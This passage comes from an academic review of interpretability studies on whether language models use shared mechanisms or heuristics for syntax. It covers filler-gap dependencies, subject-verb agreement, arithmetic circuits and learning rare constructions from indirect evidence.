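However, the transfer was stronger when the fillers in the training and test sentences were both people ("who") or both things ("what"). At the verb, in the smallest model, such a match added about 4 points to an average score of about 9, while including the tested construction in the training made no significant difference. Grammars don't usually have separate rules for "who" and "what". The experiment's design may partly explain the effect of matching, since the expected object was "him" for people and "it" for things, and a direction could learn to suppress just one of these pronouns.

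Boguraev and colleagues also trained directions on one construction at a time. Some constructions acted as sources, whose directions worked well on other constructions, and others as sinks, on which directions from elsewhere worked well. Rarer constructions, especially pseudo-clefts, tended to be sinks, and frequent ones tended weakly to be sources. The researchers concluded that rare constructions rely on mechanisms the model developed for similar, frequent ones. Relative clauses, the most frequent construction, were poor sources, and topicalisation was a poor sink. The researchers attributed both exceptions to grammatical differences from the other constructions. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and seven constructions are too few to test it well. Their transfer score also divides a direction's effect on the tested construction by its effect on the one it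 was trained on, so a construction whose next word is easy to change would look like a sink whatever mechanism it used.

Transfer between clauses was weakest, when directions learned from sentences with one clause were applied to sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked up to "nurse", where the two kinds of sentence still look the same. Their effect dropped at "said" and recovered only gradually, though it was clearly above the controls again at "liked". A single rule for displaced phrases should apply whether or not another clause intervenes. But a model may need another mechanism to carry the filler past a verb that it doesn't belong to, and a direction learned from short sentences would not capture that mechanism.

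### The same attention heads

Boguraev and colleagues intervened on a layer's whole output, so they couldn't tell which components had supplied the information. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, repeated the comparison with interchange interventions on individual attention heads. They used seven constructions of the same kinds, with a larger vocabulary and several possible next words for each. In Pythia-1B, heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 stood out in all seven constructions. These heads pass information about the filler to the last word before the gap. The same heads stood out in 20 natural sentences, but a control task about capital cities gave a different pattern. Two Gemma 3 models also had shared mechanisms.

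The method doesn't always reveal a shared mechanism. Kumon and Yanaka also studied "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context, such as a negative ("No student has ever left") or a conditional ("if the guest ever leaves"). They found no single mechanism across eight such contexts, and the important components varied.

They then amplified the output of the three heads by up to 50 per cent. Accuracy on displaced phrases rose or held steady in nearly every BLiMP category that tests them, including those with gaps in positions they hadn't used to find the heads. Performance also improved on agreement between subjects and verbs separated by other words. The heads may therefore carry information about several kinds of grammatical link. Davies's condition allows this, since one state can be a common factor for more than one rule. But it means we shouldn't identify these heads with the rule for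 displaced phrases.

Their interventions exchanged activations only between sentences of the same construction, so they show that the same heads matter across constructions, but not that the heads carry the same information in each. A head could represent the filler of a question in one way and the filler of a cleft in another. Boguraev and colleagues' transfer results suggest otherwise, and the two studies together make a stronger case for a common factor than either does alone. However, Kumon and Yanaka found that directions learned by distributed alignment search worked poorly on sentences with new words and a new template, so some of the transfer between constructions may depend on the wording that all the test sentences shared.

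*Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) extended the approach to a kind of island. People readily accept "I know what she looked down and saw __" but dislike "I know what she hates art and loves __", although both have a gap in the second of two joined verb phrases. Across 25 models, how strongly the model linked the filler to the gap correlated with human ratings at between 0.54 and 0.80. In three of the smaller models, directions learned from ordinary embedded questions also worked on these sentences, and worked better where the model predicted a gap more strongly. Boguraev and Mahowald concluded that the model uses its usual mechanism for both kinds of sentence and blocks it to different degrees depending on the words involved.

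### A model trained on a hundred million words

Web-trained models like Pythia have read far more text than any person. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, studied a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, trained on about 100 million words of text chosen to resemble what an English-speaking child might meet by the age of 12. They learned directions from main questions, which are common, and from topicalisation, which children almost never hear. The scores after training on the full 100 million tokens were:

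| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

A direction from topicalisation achieved 74 per cent of the full effect on questions, and one from questions achieved 63 per cent on topicalisation. The two constructions therefore share much, but not all, of what the model represents about a filler. Desai and Nair had expected stronger transfer from questions, the more frequent construction, and the opposite result doesn't fit the idea that frequent constructions are the sources. It is unclear whether the difference lasts. They write in the text that transfer becomes similar both ways with further training, but in a caption that the difference persists. They also acknowledge that punctuation might have affected the results, because they used it to measure the model's expectation of a gap.

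The shared mechanism took a long time to develop. The scores for questions were near 0.8 after one million tokens and about 3 after ten million, and strong effects (scores above 8) appeared only after about 50 million. Children show some sensitivity to these dependencies by 18 months, and ten million tokens corresponds to the language they encounter between the ages of two and five. Desai and Nair concluded that human learners need built-in biases specific to language. Their evidence shows that this model learns more slowly than a child, but not why. The model had only text, while a child hears speech, sees what people are talking about and can interact with them.

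Frequency mattered in Pythia-1B too. Kumon and Yanaka found that the effect of interventions on embedded questions had nearly reached its final level after 4,000 of the 143,000 training steps. For pseudo-clefts, which are much rarer, it was still below its final level after 10,000 steps. But the model ended up using the same mechanism for both constructions, so slow learning of a rare construction isn't evidence that the finished model has a separate rule for it.

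Most of these experiments test only whether a model predicts a gap, but the linguists' single rule must also respect islands. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn two kinds of island. So a small model could have one mechanism for predicting gaps without having the linguists' whole rule.

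### Teaching one construction and testing the others

Howitt and colleagues approached the question through learning, using a recurrent network trained on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. This older design reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. They measured the probability the network assigned to the next words with and without a filler. If a network has learned the dependency, a filler should make a gap more probable and an ordinary object less probable. The original network showed this pattern in simple embedded questions and clefts, and in sentences such as "That goat is tough to catch __", but not in topicalisation.

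They then retrained the network on the original text plus 864 cleft sentences, half with gaps and half without. The added sentences didn't improve its handling of topicalisation, as they might have if a single representation lay behind all the constructions. Sensitivity to islands improved for clefts and questions but worsened for "tough" sentences. In a second experiment, training on 864 topicalisation sentences didn't fully teach the network even that construction. It learned to predict a gap after a filler, but an ordinary object had lower surprisal with a filler than without one, when it should have had higher.

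The extra clefts affected other constructions, but in ways that no single rule for displaced phrases would predict. This counts against a single rule in the network, because revising a state that several constructions share should affect all of them.

The test has two weaknesses, though. The network already handled simple clefts, so the added sentences mostly fit what it had learned and left little to revise. And a network with one rule might still fail at topicalisation if it didn't recognise the opening phrase as a filler. A better test would retrain the network on a new form of one construction, such as questions with a pronoun in the gap, and check whether its handling of relative clauses and clefts changes too.

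Howitt and colleagues' results don't contradict Desai and Nair's, even though the two models were trained on similar amounts of text. The studies used different architectures and addressed different questions. Extra training on one construction may not improve another that shares much of its internal mechanism, if the model mostly learns to recognise the construction it is trained on.

### Agreement, and languages other than English

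Agreement offers a comparison because linguists distinguish several kinds of it, such as agreement between subject and verb ("the lions are"), determiner and noun ("these lions"), and pronoun and antecedent ("the lions saw themselves"). In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for shared units (single positions in a model's lists of activations). For each of 67 grammatical patterns, they identified the 1 per cent of units in each of seven models that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Removing these units reduced accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for randomly chosen units.

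Units for one kind of agreement overlapped with those for another by 15 to 23 per cent, and with those for patterns unrelated to agreement by only 6 to 8 per cent. This suggests that different kinds of agreement share some resources, though far from all. That conclusion is a little shaky, because the agreement units also overlapped by 13 per cent with units that responded when one noun or verb was replaced with another. No unit in any model was among the chosen 1 per cent for all 67 patterns, which Kryvosheieva and colleagues took as evidence against general-purpose syntax units. Displaced phrases could still share a mechanism, since a direction like the ones Boguraev and colleagues learned can be spread over many units that wouldn't stand out individually.

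The same study found overlap between kinds of agreement in Russian and Chinese. In a comparison of 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement. The interventions on displaced phrases described above were all in English. Desai and Nair note that studies of model predictions have had more mixed results in Norwegian and Dutch, whose filler-gap constructions differ from those of English. It is therefore unknown whether a model of another language would have a shared mechanism for displaced phrases, or whether a multilingual model would share one between languages.

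### One rule with adjustments

For the transformers studied so far, the evidence favours one rule with adjustments for each construction. If each construction had a separate rule, it would be hard to explain why a direction learned from six constructions works on the seventh, or why the same three heads matter in all of them.

Imperfect transfer is not by itself a reason to reject a single rule. A grammar with one rule linking fillers to gaps still needs other axioms to specify what counts as a filler. The filler is a question word in "I know who the man liked" and an ordinary noun phrase in "Actually, the boy the man liked". The derivations of the two sentences share the axiom for the link but not the axioms for recognising fillers. A model that mirrored this grammar would have one mechanism for the link and several for recognising fillers, and a direction learned from one construction would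 probably reflect both the link and the recognition of that construction's filler.

However, some of the adjustments don't correspond to anything in such a grammar. One is the difference between "who" and "what", if it persists in a design that doesn't tie each to its own pronoun. Another is the weak transfer between one-clause and two-clause sentences. If the model has separate mechanisms for nearby and distant gaps, neither is a causal common factor for the whole rule, even if each transfers well from questions to clefts. The average scores in these studies make a common factor across constructions likely, but they don't establish how many sentences within each construction the shared heads contribute to.

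## Heuristics compared with rules

The attention heads that link fillers to gaps seem to follow a rule that holds across constructions. But a model can also get most sentences right without any mechanism for the rule, by using a heuristic that fails only when its cue and the rule give different answers.

For English verbs, agreeing with the nearest noun often gives the same result as agreeing with the subject, because the nearest noun is the subject or happens to have the same number. The table compares both procedures with two other shortcuts:

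| Beginning of the sentence | Always "is" | Nearest noun | First noun | Subject (the rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is | is | is | is |
| The keys to the cabinets | is | are | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | is | is | are | are |
| Behind the cabinets, the key | is | is | are | is |
| Behind the cabinet, the keys to the drawer | is | is | is | are |

Only sentences in which the cue and the rule give different answers can show which one a model uses. Correct completions of sentences like "The key to the cabinet" don't show this, however many are tested. A correct completion of "The keys to the cabinet" rules out the nearest noun as the cue but not the first noun, and only the last sentence in the table separates the rule from all three shortcuts. Tests that lack such sentences leave a circuit's function uncertain. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation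 in GPT-2* acknowledges that its heads might simply attend to the first token, or to a proper noun, and have nothing to do with agreement.

A heuristic also differs from a rule with listed exceptions. English has a few such exceptions, including "A number of visitors are waiting", where the verb is plural although "number" is singular. A speaker can memorise these phrases one by one and follow the rule everywhere else. A heuristic's failures are mistakes, and there is no fixed list of them. The two can be hard to tell apart if a model combines the nearest-noun heuristic with a memory that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are". To expose the heuristic, researchers need conflict cases that the model is unlikely to have seen, such as "The ladders to the attic".

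### From word frequency to the subject

An attractor is a noun that comes between subject and verb and might draw the verb into agreeing with it. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016) used attractors to test recurrent networks. The networks did very well overall, but their accuracy fell as more attractors differed from the subject in grammatical number, and with four such attractors it was worse than guessing, as *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) recounts. People also make more agreement errors when there is an attractor, according to *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (2018).

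In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tracked such heuristics through ten training runs of each Pythia model from 14 to 410 million parameters, scoring each combination of subject and attractor separately. At first the models almost always preferred "is", the more frequent word, to "are", whatever the subject. Between roughly 128 and 512 training steps, accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects, both alone and with a plural attractor, but fell for singular subjects with a plural attractor, as the nearest-noun heuristic predicts. After that, accuracy improved in all conditions. Verbs such as "admire" went through the same stages from the opposite starting point, because their plural form is more frequent. Averaging accuracy over all conditions hides most of these changes.

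Michaelov and Arnett call their study exploratory. Behaviour that fits a heuristic doesn't prove that the model computes that heuristic, and later improvement doesn't prove that the model has stopped using it. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Pythia-1B got 99.0 per cent of sentence pairs right after 2,000 steps but only 94.8 per cent at the end of training, and the remaining errors involved a noun of the opposite number between subject and verb.

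### Syntactic features and word detectors

Looking inside a model can show whether cues and grammatical categories operate side by side. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) does this with garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards one structure and then turn out to have another. "After the politician signed the bill" can be followed by a comma, if the bill is what he signed, or by "was", if the bill is the subject of a new clause. Pythia-70M gave the comma a higher probability than "was".

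To see why, Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that re-express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large stock. Each feature tends to respond to something recognisable. They kept the features that most affected the choice between the two continuations, 65 for sentences like this one and 155 for a second type, such as "The guitarist knew the song". They labelled each feature by looking at the text that activated it most.

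Many features in the upper layers were grammatical. One responded to the ends of subordinate clauses, another to the subjects of embedded clauses, and another to objects. But most of the features were in the lowest layers, and each responded to one particular word. One responded only to "the". That word should make no difference to whether "the bill" is an object or a subject, yet the feature influenced the model's preference.

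The grammatical features did affect the output. When the researchers raised the subject features at "bill", switched off the object features and adjusted the features for clause endings, the model preferred "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

It is less clear that the word detectors are heuristics. Any mechanism for the rule has to start from words, since it matters whether the verb needs an object, as "rejected" does and "signed" doesn't. A word detector is a shortcut only if it influences the output without going through grammatical features, and Hanna and Mueller didn't test what the connections between features do. Their circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they scored 3.48 for the "politician" sentences and 0.20 for the "guitarist" ones, so important features are missing from the account.

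They also asked a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, questions about complete sentences. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", for example, the right answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no. Gemma answered well above chance, but the features behind its answers hardly overlapped with those that had predicted the next word. Many of the most influential ones promoted "Yes" or "No", for instance by responding to phrases such as "Certainly". If knowing a sentence's structure should explain both how a model continues the sentence and how it answers questions about it, the grammatical features that predicted the next word fall short, because they explain only how the model continues the sentence.

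### How narrow rules add up to broad competence

Arithmetic shows more clearly how a model can succeed without a general procedure. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four models, chiefly Llama 3 8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the final position, and the multilayer perceptrons in the upper half of the model then produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers were enough to account for the answers, and 91 per cent of these neurons each fitted a simple pattern. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

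Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". No neuron computes 158, but several together can single it out. Suppose, in an invented example, that three neurons each add 1 to the score of every number that fits their pattern:

| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 165 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
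| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the "ends in 8" neuron fails to respond, 158 ties with every other number from 150 to 165. Real failures are somewhat similar. When Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 wrong answers with 50 right ones, the wrong answers had no fewer relevant neurons, but those neurons together favoured the correct number slightly less. Removing one type of neuron lowered accuracy on the questions it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy did not fall further because the other types still contributed.

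The researchers identified these patterns by inspection, and a model that splits numbers into single digits might work differently. Later work has supported the general picture, though. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum, around 92, with separate calculations of its last digit.

The word "heuristic" is slightly misleading here, because many of the neurons are better described as partial mechanisms, each supplying true but incomplete information. For example, subtracting a smaller number that ends in 8 from a number that ends in 6 always gives a result that ends in 8, so this cue always agrees with the rules of subtraction. By Davies's condition, a model with such neurons could tacitly know a theory with many narrow axioms about ranges and final digits. It would not know the school method of subtracting column by column, because none of its states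 correspond to the steps of that method.

### Shallow heads that the rule needs

Heuristics might compete with a mechanism for the rule until training replaces one with the other. This is a common explanation for small networks that first memorise their training examples and generalise much later. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) tested it on BERT, a 2018 language model that they trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Sentences that share many words often do follow from one another, so a model can score well by counting shared words. But such a model would wrongly judge that "The doctor advised the president" follows from "The president advised the doctor".

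The researchers removed parts of the trained model while trying to preserve its answers. Different searches that each removed half of the components produced smaller networks with similar accuracy on ordinary examples but very different accuracy on the misleading ones. The same nine attention heads appeared in all of these networks, and in sparser ones that failed almost completely on the misleading examples. Four of the nine attend to words that occur in both sentences. The researchers called the nine heads the heuristic core.

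If the core competed with a better mechanism, removing it should have helped on the misleading examples. Instead it often did great damage:

| Heads removed from the full model | Accuracy on ordinary examples | Accuracy when subject and object swap places |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| One head outside the core, on average | 83.2% | 86.2% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| Three core heads together | 80.4% | 3.6% |

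Bhaskar and colleagues concluded that the model learned to generalise by adding heads that use the core's output. For example, to notice that "doctor" and "president" have changed places, a model first has to find both words in both sentences. So the same head can serve a heuristic in a small network and something more like a rule in the full model. Whether a procedure is shallow depends on what the rest of the model does with a head's output. A core head that contributes to every response is a common factor, but not necessarily a mechanism for the rule.

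The full model was only partly successful, getting 33 per cent right on pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results with GPT-2, though with some differences, and warned that models with billions of parameters might generalise differently.

### One treatment of agreement or many

Whether a network has a unified treatment of agreement is a question that Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, put to a recurrent network trained on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. They took the model's score for the singular verb minus its score for the plural verb, and calculated how this difference would respond to a small change in each weight. The resulting list of numbers, the gradient, shows which weights matter for that sentence. They then compared the gradients *g*₁ and *g*₂ of two sentences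 by their cosine:

similarity = (*g*₁ · *g*₂) / (‖*g*₁‖ ‖*g*₂‖)

Dividing by the lengths of the two lists makes the similarity depend only on their directions. The similarity is 1 if the lists point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Three tiny invented networks show what to expect. In the first, a single weight *w* multiplies the subject's number, which is +1 for singular and −1 for plural. Raising *w* makes the network favour singular verbs after singular subjects and plural verbs after plural ones.

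| Network | Two subjects of the same number | One singular and one plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| One weight for the agreement rule | 1 | −1 |
| A separate weight for each sentence | 0 | 0 |
| A general preference for singular verbs | 1 | 1 |

Mitchell and Bowers found similarities of around 0.35 for different verbs after the same words. The similarities were mostly close to 0 for different verbs in different sentences, and more than three-quarters were positive even when one subject was singular and the other plural. This pattern resembles separate weights combined with a slight general preference. They concluded that the network had no unified concept of agreement. They also found that it learned agreement about equally well in English text with the ends of sentences reversed, which they took as a sign that it doesn't learn as people do.

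The first conclusion is stronger than the measure supports. Suppose that two sentences each depend equally on 100 weights and have only one of those weights in common. Their similarity is then only 0.01, although the shared weight affects both. Davies's condition requires a shared state, but that state can be small. Still, the positive values for singular and plural pairs are awkward for the view that this network had such a state.

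Another finding about recurrent networks fits the idea of partial mechanisms better. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports that a small group of units carried the subject's number across intervening clauses, but only for the outermost subject. In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are", these units would handle the agreement between "keys" and "are" but not between "man" and "holds".

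Transformers seem to come closer to a single mechanism. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* tracks the neurons at the subject that carry at least half of the agreement signal in Pythia-1B. There were 42 after 8,000 training steps, 21 after 18,000, and 41 again by 50,000. Two attention heads carried the signal early in training, and a different head carried it at the end. Researchers found the final simplified circuit using sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are", but it also worked on sentences with relative clauses, sentences with no intervening noun, and sentences from Wikipedia. This is good evidence for a common factor in this model, although the circuit captures only the main channel for agreement.

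A much smaller transformer shows how training sentences can encourage such a mechanism. In a pilot experiment in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), each attractor was randomly singular or plural, so the nearest noun was useless as a cue. In three of four training runs, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent when researchers blocked a single attention link from subject to verb. But every sentence followed a fixed template, so if the subject always came first, a first-noun heuristic would have worked equally well.

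### When heuristics amount to knowing the rule

Under Davies's condition, a model does not know the agreement rule just because its heuristics together cover every case, since the listiform speaker also covers every case. Nobody can check complete coverage for English anyway, because the number of sentences has no limit.

Getting the conflict cases right is stronger evidence, but heuristics can compensate for one another's failures. A model could make the verb agree with the nearest noun but ignore any noun that follows a preposition. It would then handle "The keys to the cabinet are" but fail on "The keys that the visitor found are". If it also ignored nouns in relative clauses, it would fail on some other construction instead. With enough such exceptions, the remaining conflict cases might be too rare to appear in any test.

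Memorised phrases cannot explain a model's success on new cases. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018) reports that recurrent networks came close to human performance and predicted agreement in four languages even in nonsense sentences, where meaning and familiar phrases give little help. But patched heuristics also apply to new cases. A model that ignores nouns after prepositions will ignore even nouns it has never seen in that position.

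The remaining question is how the model resolves conflicts between its heuristics. If each heuristic just adds to the score of "is" or "are", the model picks the verb with the higher score, and nothing in it needs to represent which noun is the subject. A shared state near the output may still turn a plural signal into a plural verb, but the rule also requires the signal to come from the subject, and that requirement would have no common factor. If instead some state marks one noun as the subject and determines which heuristic prevails in every sentence, that state is a causal common factor for the requirement. The heuristics would then be different ways of carrying out a single rule.

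Researchers could look for such a state by moving it from one noun to another and checking whether the verb then agrees with the new noun. There is little evidence on arbitration so far. Hanna and Mueller found that features for both readings of garden-path sentences were active at the same time, but they could not determine whether any mechanism chooses between them.

### Parallel mechanisms and understanding

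Some critics think language models have only heuristics. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has described them this way, and François Chollet speaks of "program templates". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, argues instead that models have a "motley mix" of mechanisms running in parallel, from memorised text to shallow shortcuts to compact circuits that embody a general principle.

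Their best example of such a circuit comes from a small transformer that researchers trained to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 13. At first the transformer memorised the examples. Much later it learned to treat each number as a rotation and to combine the rotations, which gives the right answer for every pair. It does this at five different speeds at once and adds up the results, because one speed alone leaves neighbouring numbers with almost the same score. Like the bag of heuristics, then, the circuit reaches its answer by adding up incomplete contributions. But each of its five calculations takes part in every sum, so each can be a common factor for addition, whereas a neuron for results between 150 and 180 takes part only in some.

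Beckmann and Queloz accept that relying on heuristics doesn't by itself disqualify a model, since people use shortcuts too. But they think people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many facts, and that this is why we trust human understanding. In a language model, worse circuits may override a good one. They cite studies of syllogisms in which a model had a circuit for logical form, but judged valid arguments less favourably when the premises were implausible.

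This is a good reason to be cautious about a model's answers, but a weaker reason to deny that it has tacit knowledge. The search for a few unifying principles is characteristic of science, as Beckmann and Queloz illustrate with a remark by Einstein. But nobody speaks English by searching for principles, and Davies's condition allows surplus mechanisms. Michaelov and Arnett go further, suggesting that if local word patterns are enough to produce grammatical text most of the time, they may be part of the explanation of grammatical ability rather than a flaw in the test.

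Pythia-1B's agreement errors may occur because other components outweigh a correct signal from the agreement head. If so, Clark's rogue account fits, and the model knows the rule but sometimes fails to apply it. If the head itself passes on the wrong grammatical number instead, the mechanism for the rule is unreliable.

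## Rare constructions and learning from indirect evidence

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", which puts a singular article before a plural noun. In text that researchers chose to approximate what a child might read and hear, only about one sentence in 5,000 contains this pattern. Rare constructions like this are a good test of how much a mechanism covers. A heuristic or partial mechanism that a model developed for frequent sentences may not extend to them, whereas a general rule applies even if the model has seen no examples of them.

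Direct evidence for a construction is the training sentences that contain it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines indirect evidence as sentences that don't contain the construction but have properties that are informative about it. "A few days" might be indirect evidence for "a beautiful five days", since it also has "a" before a plural noun. Whether a sentence counts as direct or indirect evidence depends on how narrowly we describe the construction. "The keys are" is direct evidence for subject-verb agreement in general, but only indirect evidence for agreement across a relative clause.

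To find out how much a model can learn from indirect evidence, researchers remove the direct evidence and train a new model on the remaining text. In *Filtered Corpus Training* (2024), Patil, Jumelet and colleagues did this for fifteen grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they filtered matching sentences out of a collection of Wikipedia text, then tested the resulting models on BLiMP. Dai and colleagues, who rebuilt the unfiltered models for their own study, describe the drops in accuracy as generally modest.

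Some filters removed a whole construction, but the filter for agreement between determiners and nouns, as in "this sketch", removed only phrases containing the nouns in BLiMP's test sentences. Training data without "these sketches" could still include "those products", so a model's success shows that it extends agreement to new nouns, which is a weaker achievement than learning agreement without examples.

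### "A beautiful five days"

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) ran a well-controlled study of a single rare construction, the pattern of "a beautiful five days". They trained small transformers on about 100 million tokens, with and without the 2,448 sentences in which they had found the pattern. They replaced the deleted sentences with extra copies of others, so that every model was trained on the same amount of text.

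The test used 2,027 examples that people had rated as clearly acceptable. Each had four altered versions, one with the adjective and number swapped ("a five beautiful days") and three with the article, adjective or number missing. Misra and Mahowald scored each phrase by:

score = (log *p*ₘ − log *p*ᵤ) / *n*

Here *p*ₘ is the probability the model gives the phrase after the preceding words, *p*ᵤ is the probability expected from its word frequencies alone, and *n* is its length. Suppose log *p*ₘ is −20 for "a beautiful five days" and −24 for "a five beautiful days", and log *p*ᵤ is −32 for both, because they contain the same four words. The scores are 3 and 2, so the model gives the right order the higher score. The model had to score the original above all four alterations, which would happen by chance 6.25 per cent of the time.

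Models trained on text that included the construction got about 70 per cent right, and models trained without it got 47 per cent. Simpler models that predict each word from the previous one or three words got none right, so short word sequences can't explain the result. Because the researchers worried that their search had missed some examples, they also trained models on text containing 300 scrambled examples, more than they thought they could have missed, and the results hardly changed.

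Another comparison suggests that the rest of English helps models learn this construction in particular. Misra and Mahowald replaced the 2,448 examples with versions in an order that English doesn't allow, as in "ninety whopping a pages". Models trained on this text got 37 per cent right on the impossible order, even though they had read it, while models that had never read the real order got 47 per cent right on the real one.

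To find out which sentences helped, the researchers removed more material from the text that already lacked the construction. The table shows how each removal affected the average score of unseen examples.

| What they removed | Example | Sentences affected | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pattern after another determiner | "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
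| "A few", "a couple" and similar phrases with a plural noun | "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large drop |
| The phrases above, and quantities with a singular verb | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large drop |
| The surplus of adjectives over numbers after "a" or "an" | "a beautiful" against "a five" | 571,874 | Large drop |

Randomly deleting as much text as in the last row did less damage than any of the removals with a large effect. We would expect the results in the second and third rows if the model had learned that English can treat a plural quantity as a single unit. The last row reflects something closer to a heuristic. Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do, so a model can prefer "a beautiful five days" to "a five beautiful days" without knowing anything about quantities. The simple word-sequence models were also sensitive to this cue.

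Removing this indirect evidence had less effect when the model had read examples of the construction itself. Direct and indirect evidence therefore partly substitute for each other, much as a backup head can hide the contribution of the head it replaces. A researcher who removed only the indirect evidence would underestimate how much a model can learn from it.

### A preference that is not only about "give"

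People can say "give her the book" or "give the book to her", and their choice depends partly on the length of each phrase. "She gave it to the visitor who had waited all morning" sounds much better than "She gave the visitor who had waited all morning it", because English speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first. A model could learn this preference from datives, which are sentences with "give" and similar verbs, or from other sentences, since English generally tends to put short phrases early.

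To separate these sources, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, trained models on altered versions of an 88-million-word corpus. They measured the preference as the correlation between how much longer the recipient was than the thing given and how strongly the model favoured putting the recipient first. A negative correlation means the model tends to put the shorter phrase first.

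| Training text | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.43 |
| Every dative in both orders | −0.33 |
| No datives | −0.24 |
| No verbs followed by two phrases of this kind | −0.22 |
| Every dative in the opposite order | 0.03 |

About half of the correlation remained when the training text contained no datives. It also remained when similar patterns such as "sprayed the paint on the wall" were removed, so the model hadn't simply learned its preference from the most similar constructions. Reversing every dative cancelled the preference but didn't reverse it, which suggests that the rest of the text still favoured the original preference.

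Yao and colleagues then reordered whole sentences in the text without datives. The models' preference for putting the shorter phrase first in datives was strongest when the sentences put short phrases first and weaker when they put long phrases first. When long phrases came first and every phrase ended with its main word, the models preferred to put the longer phrase first in datives, although they had seen none. This is strong evidence that a model can apply a pattern from the language as a whole to a construction it has never seen. But the pattern is a tendency that concerns all kinds of phrases, so a model that has learned it might have no state that corresponds to an axiom about datives.

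Whether the recipient was a person had a less consistent effect. The models had no reliable general preference for putting people first, but they did prefer particular orders with particular verbs, such as "write me a letter" and "leave it to me". Some of these survived even when the training text contained no datives. Yao and colleagues left open where these preferences came from.

### Finding the indirect evidence

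The researchers in these experiments had to guess which sentences might help. Dai and colleagues instead searched the training text for them, using the same fifteen patterns as Patil and colleagues and five transformers that differed only in their starting points. They relied on influence functions, which estimate how a small change in the weight of one training sentence would affect a model's behaviour. Their score for a sentence was:

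influence = (*q* · *Bg*) / √(*g* · *Bg*)

Here *g* is the gradient of the model's error on the training sentence, and *q* is the gradient of its error on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical test sentences. If the two point the same way, learning from the training sentence improves the model's grammar. *B* corrects for large differences in how much parameter changes affect the training error, and the denominator stops sentences with large gradients from dominating the ranking.

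For each pattern, Dai and colleagues set aside the direct evidence, removed the 60,000 most influential sentences from the rest, about 2.5 per cent of the text, and retrained the model. For all fifteen patterns in all five models, accuracy on new test sentences fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences selected for one pattern reduced accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points, so the sentences weren't just useful for grammar in general.

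In sentences like "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", one of the patterns requires "themselves" to match the whole subject, not a noun inside the relative clause such as "Victoria". An influential sentence for this pattern was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the pronoun and the subject but no relative clause. Similar partial matches were common. In the eleven patterns where Dai and colleagues could measure it, the influential sentences met a median of 4.7 times as many of the filter's structural conditions as random sentences did, but shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences. This counts against the idea that the models succeed mainly by recognising familiar words.

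Two patterns from the same grammatical category, such as two kinds of subject-verb agreement, shared an average of 11.7 per cent of their influential sentences, compared with 5.8 per cent for patterns from different categories. Related patterns therefore do support one another, but most of the indirect evidence for each pattern is specific to that pattern. If each category had a single rule, we would expect more overlap, though a test based on one kind of sentence may favour training sentences that suit its wording.

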